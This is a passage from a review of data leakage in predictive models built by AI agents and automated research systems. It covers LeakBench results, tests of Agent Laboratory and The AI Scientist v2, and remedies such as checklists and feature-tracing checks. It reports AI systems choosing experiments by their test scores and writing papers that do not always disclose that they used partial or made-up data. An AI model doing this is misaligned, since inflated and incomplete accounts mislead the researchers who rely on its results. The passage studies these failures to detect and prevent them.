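AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task in steps, now build predictive models. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose leaky features. The agents had to build a model that predicts death in hospital from simulated records and maximise its AUROC. Three of the available features could be known only after admission: length of stay, procedures performed, and complications that arose in hospital. The table shows how many runs used at least one of them.

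| Model and date of test | No prediction time given | Told to predict at admission |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V3, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In a separate chat-based test, Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaky features under both instructions. The August results are less reliable because the full logs no longer exist. With only ten runs, observing no use of the leaky features is compatible with a true rate of use of up to 31%.

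The agents in the first column didn't break any instruction. Whether length of stay is a legitimate feature depends on the prediction time, which nobody had given them. A simple program with no language model, which repeatedly adds the feature that most improves AUROC, also chose all three leaky features, so maximising a score is enough to produce the problem. The difference between the columns for the two newer models is good evidence for fixing the prediction time before a person or an agent starts building a model.

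In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a whole research project and write the paper. To find out whether the systems looked at test labels, the researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of symbols and flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest cheating.

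Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system used test labels for training. But some runs used only part of the data or made up new data, and the resulting papers didn't always disclose this. One run of Agent Laboratory reached 71% accuracy, above the 70% limit, because the system had tested on a subset of the data.

They did find a form of split leakage in how both systems choose which experiments to report. They took five experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. The systems' choices shifted towards the experiments with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. Reporting the best of several test scores inflates the result, just as picking the best of ten random seeds does. The tests used models from 2025, but a better language model wouldn't necessarily fix the fault, because the systems are designed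 so that the part that makes the choice sees the test results.

Estimates of how often AI-written analyses leak depend on which kinds of leakage are checked for. *ML2B* (2025), a benchmark of machine-learning programs written by language models, found possible leakage in only 4% of submissions after removing false alarms. It checked whether the training code had access to the data used for prediction. An agent that adds length of stay to a model for use at admission would pass that check, so the 4% doesn't contradict the results in *LeakBench*.

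### Checklists and other remedies

Kapoor and Narayanan tested their 21-question model info sheet on the four flawed civil war papers and found that it would have exposed every error. According to the Princeton University page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. But Kapoor and Narayanan already knew what the errors were, so the test doesn't show that researchers who had overlooked a leak would find it by answering the questions.

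They also acknowledge that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, that a wrong answer may give reviewers false confidence, and that authors and reviewers need some knowledge of machine learning. But they argue that a specific wrong answer is easier to challenge than no answer.

REFORMS, the reporting standards they later developed with colleagues, has 32 items agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines. It covers leakage and other problems, such as exaggerated claims about where a model will work. The AI Snake Oil post supports it by citing research in other fields, where reporting standards have improved the quality of studies, but also says that a checklist is "far from enough".

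Better reporting makes leakage easier for others to find. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues could identify the blood-pressure drugs in the Maine model only because its developers had published a ranking of features. But better reporting doesn't by itself prevent leakage, since researchers can openly report that they used billing codes to predict deaths.

The kidney studies give a rough idea of how much work remains for TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for medical prediction. Two-thirds of the 169 studies appeared in 2024 or later, and the guideline's 2015 predecessor had already drawn attention to the moment of prediction. Yet the reviewers didn't rate the risk of bias from the features as low in any of them. This isn't a fair test of the guideline, because many of the researchers may never have used it. A better test would randomly assign some of a journal's submissions to use the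 checklist, then have auditors re-run the code for all the submissions.

The evidence for sharing code and records of the work is more direct. Luo and colleagues used a language model to look for flaws in projects carried out by AI systems. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals require logs and code for AI-generated research. The civil war study also supports sharing, since Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the four papers only because the authors had shared everything.

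Other remedies try to stop leakage while the program is being written or run. *MLE-STAR* (2025), an agent that builds machine-learning models, uses a language model to check whether test data have influenced the training, and rewrites the code if the check finds that they have. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) proposes software that blocks certain leaky steps. It argues that only enforcement by the software can keep up when machines produce programs faster than people can read them, but it claims to guarantee protection only in the cases its rules cover.

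Such rules can also cover leaky features if someone records when each source column becomes available. Bao and colleagues built a check that traces every feature back to its source columns and rejects it if any of them was unavailable at prediction time. When they gave the leaky columns ordinary-looking names, a filter that searched for suspicious names went from catching all ten cases to none, while the tracing check still caught all ten. But the tracing check depends on the availability records being correct, and independent clinical experts haven't yet reviewed them.
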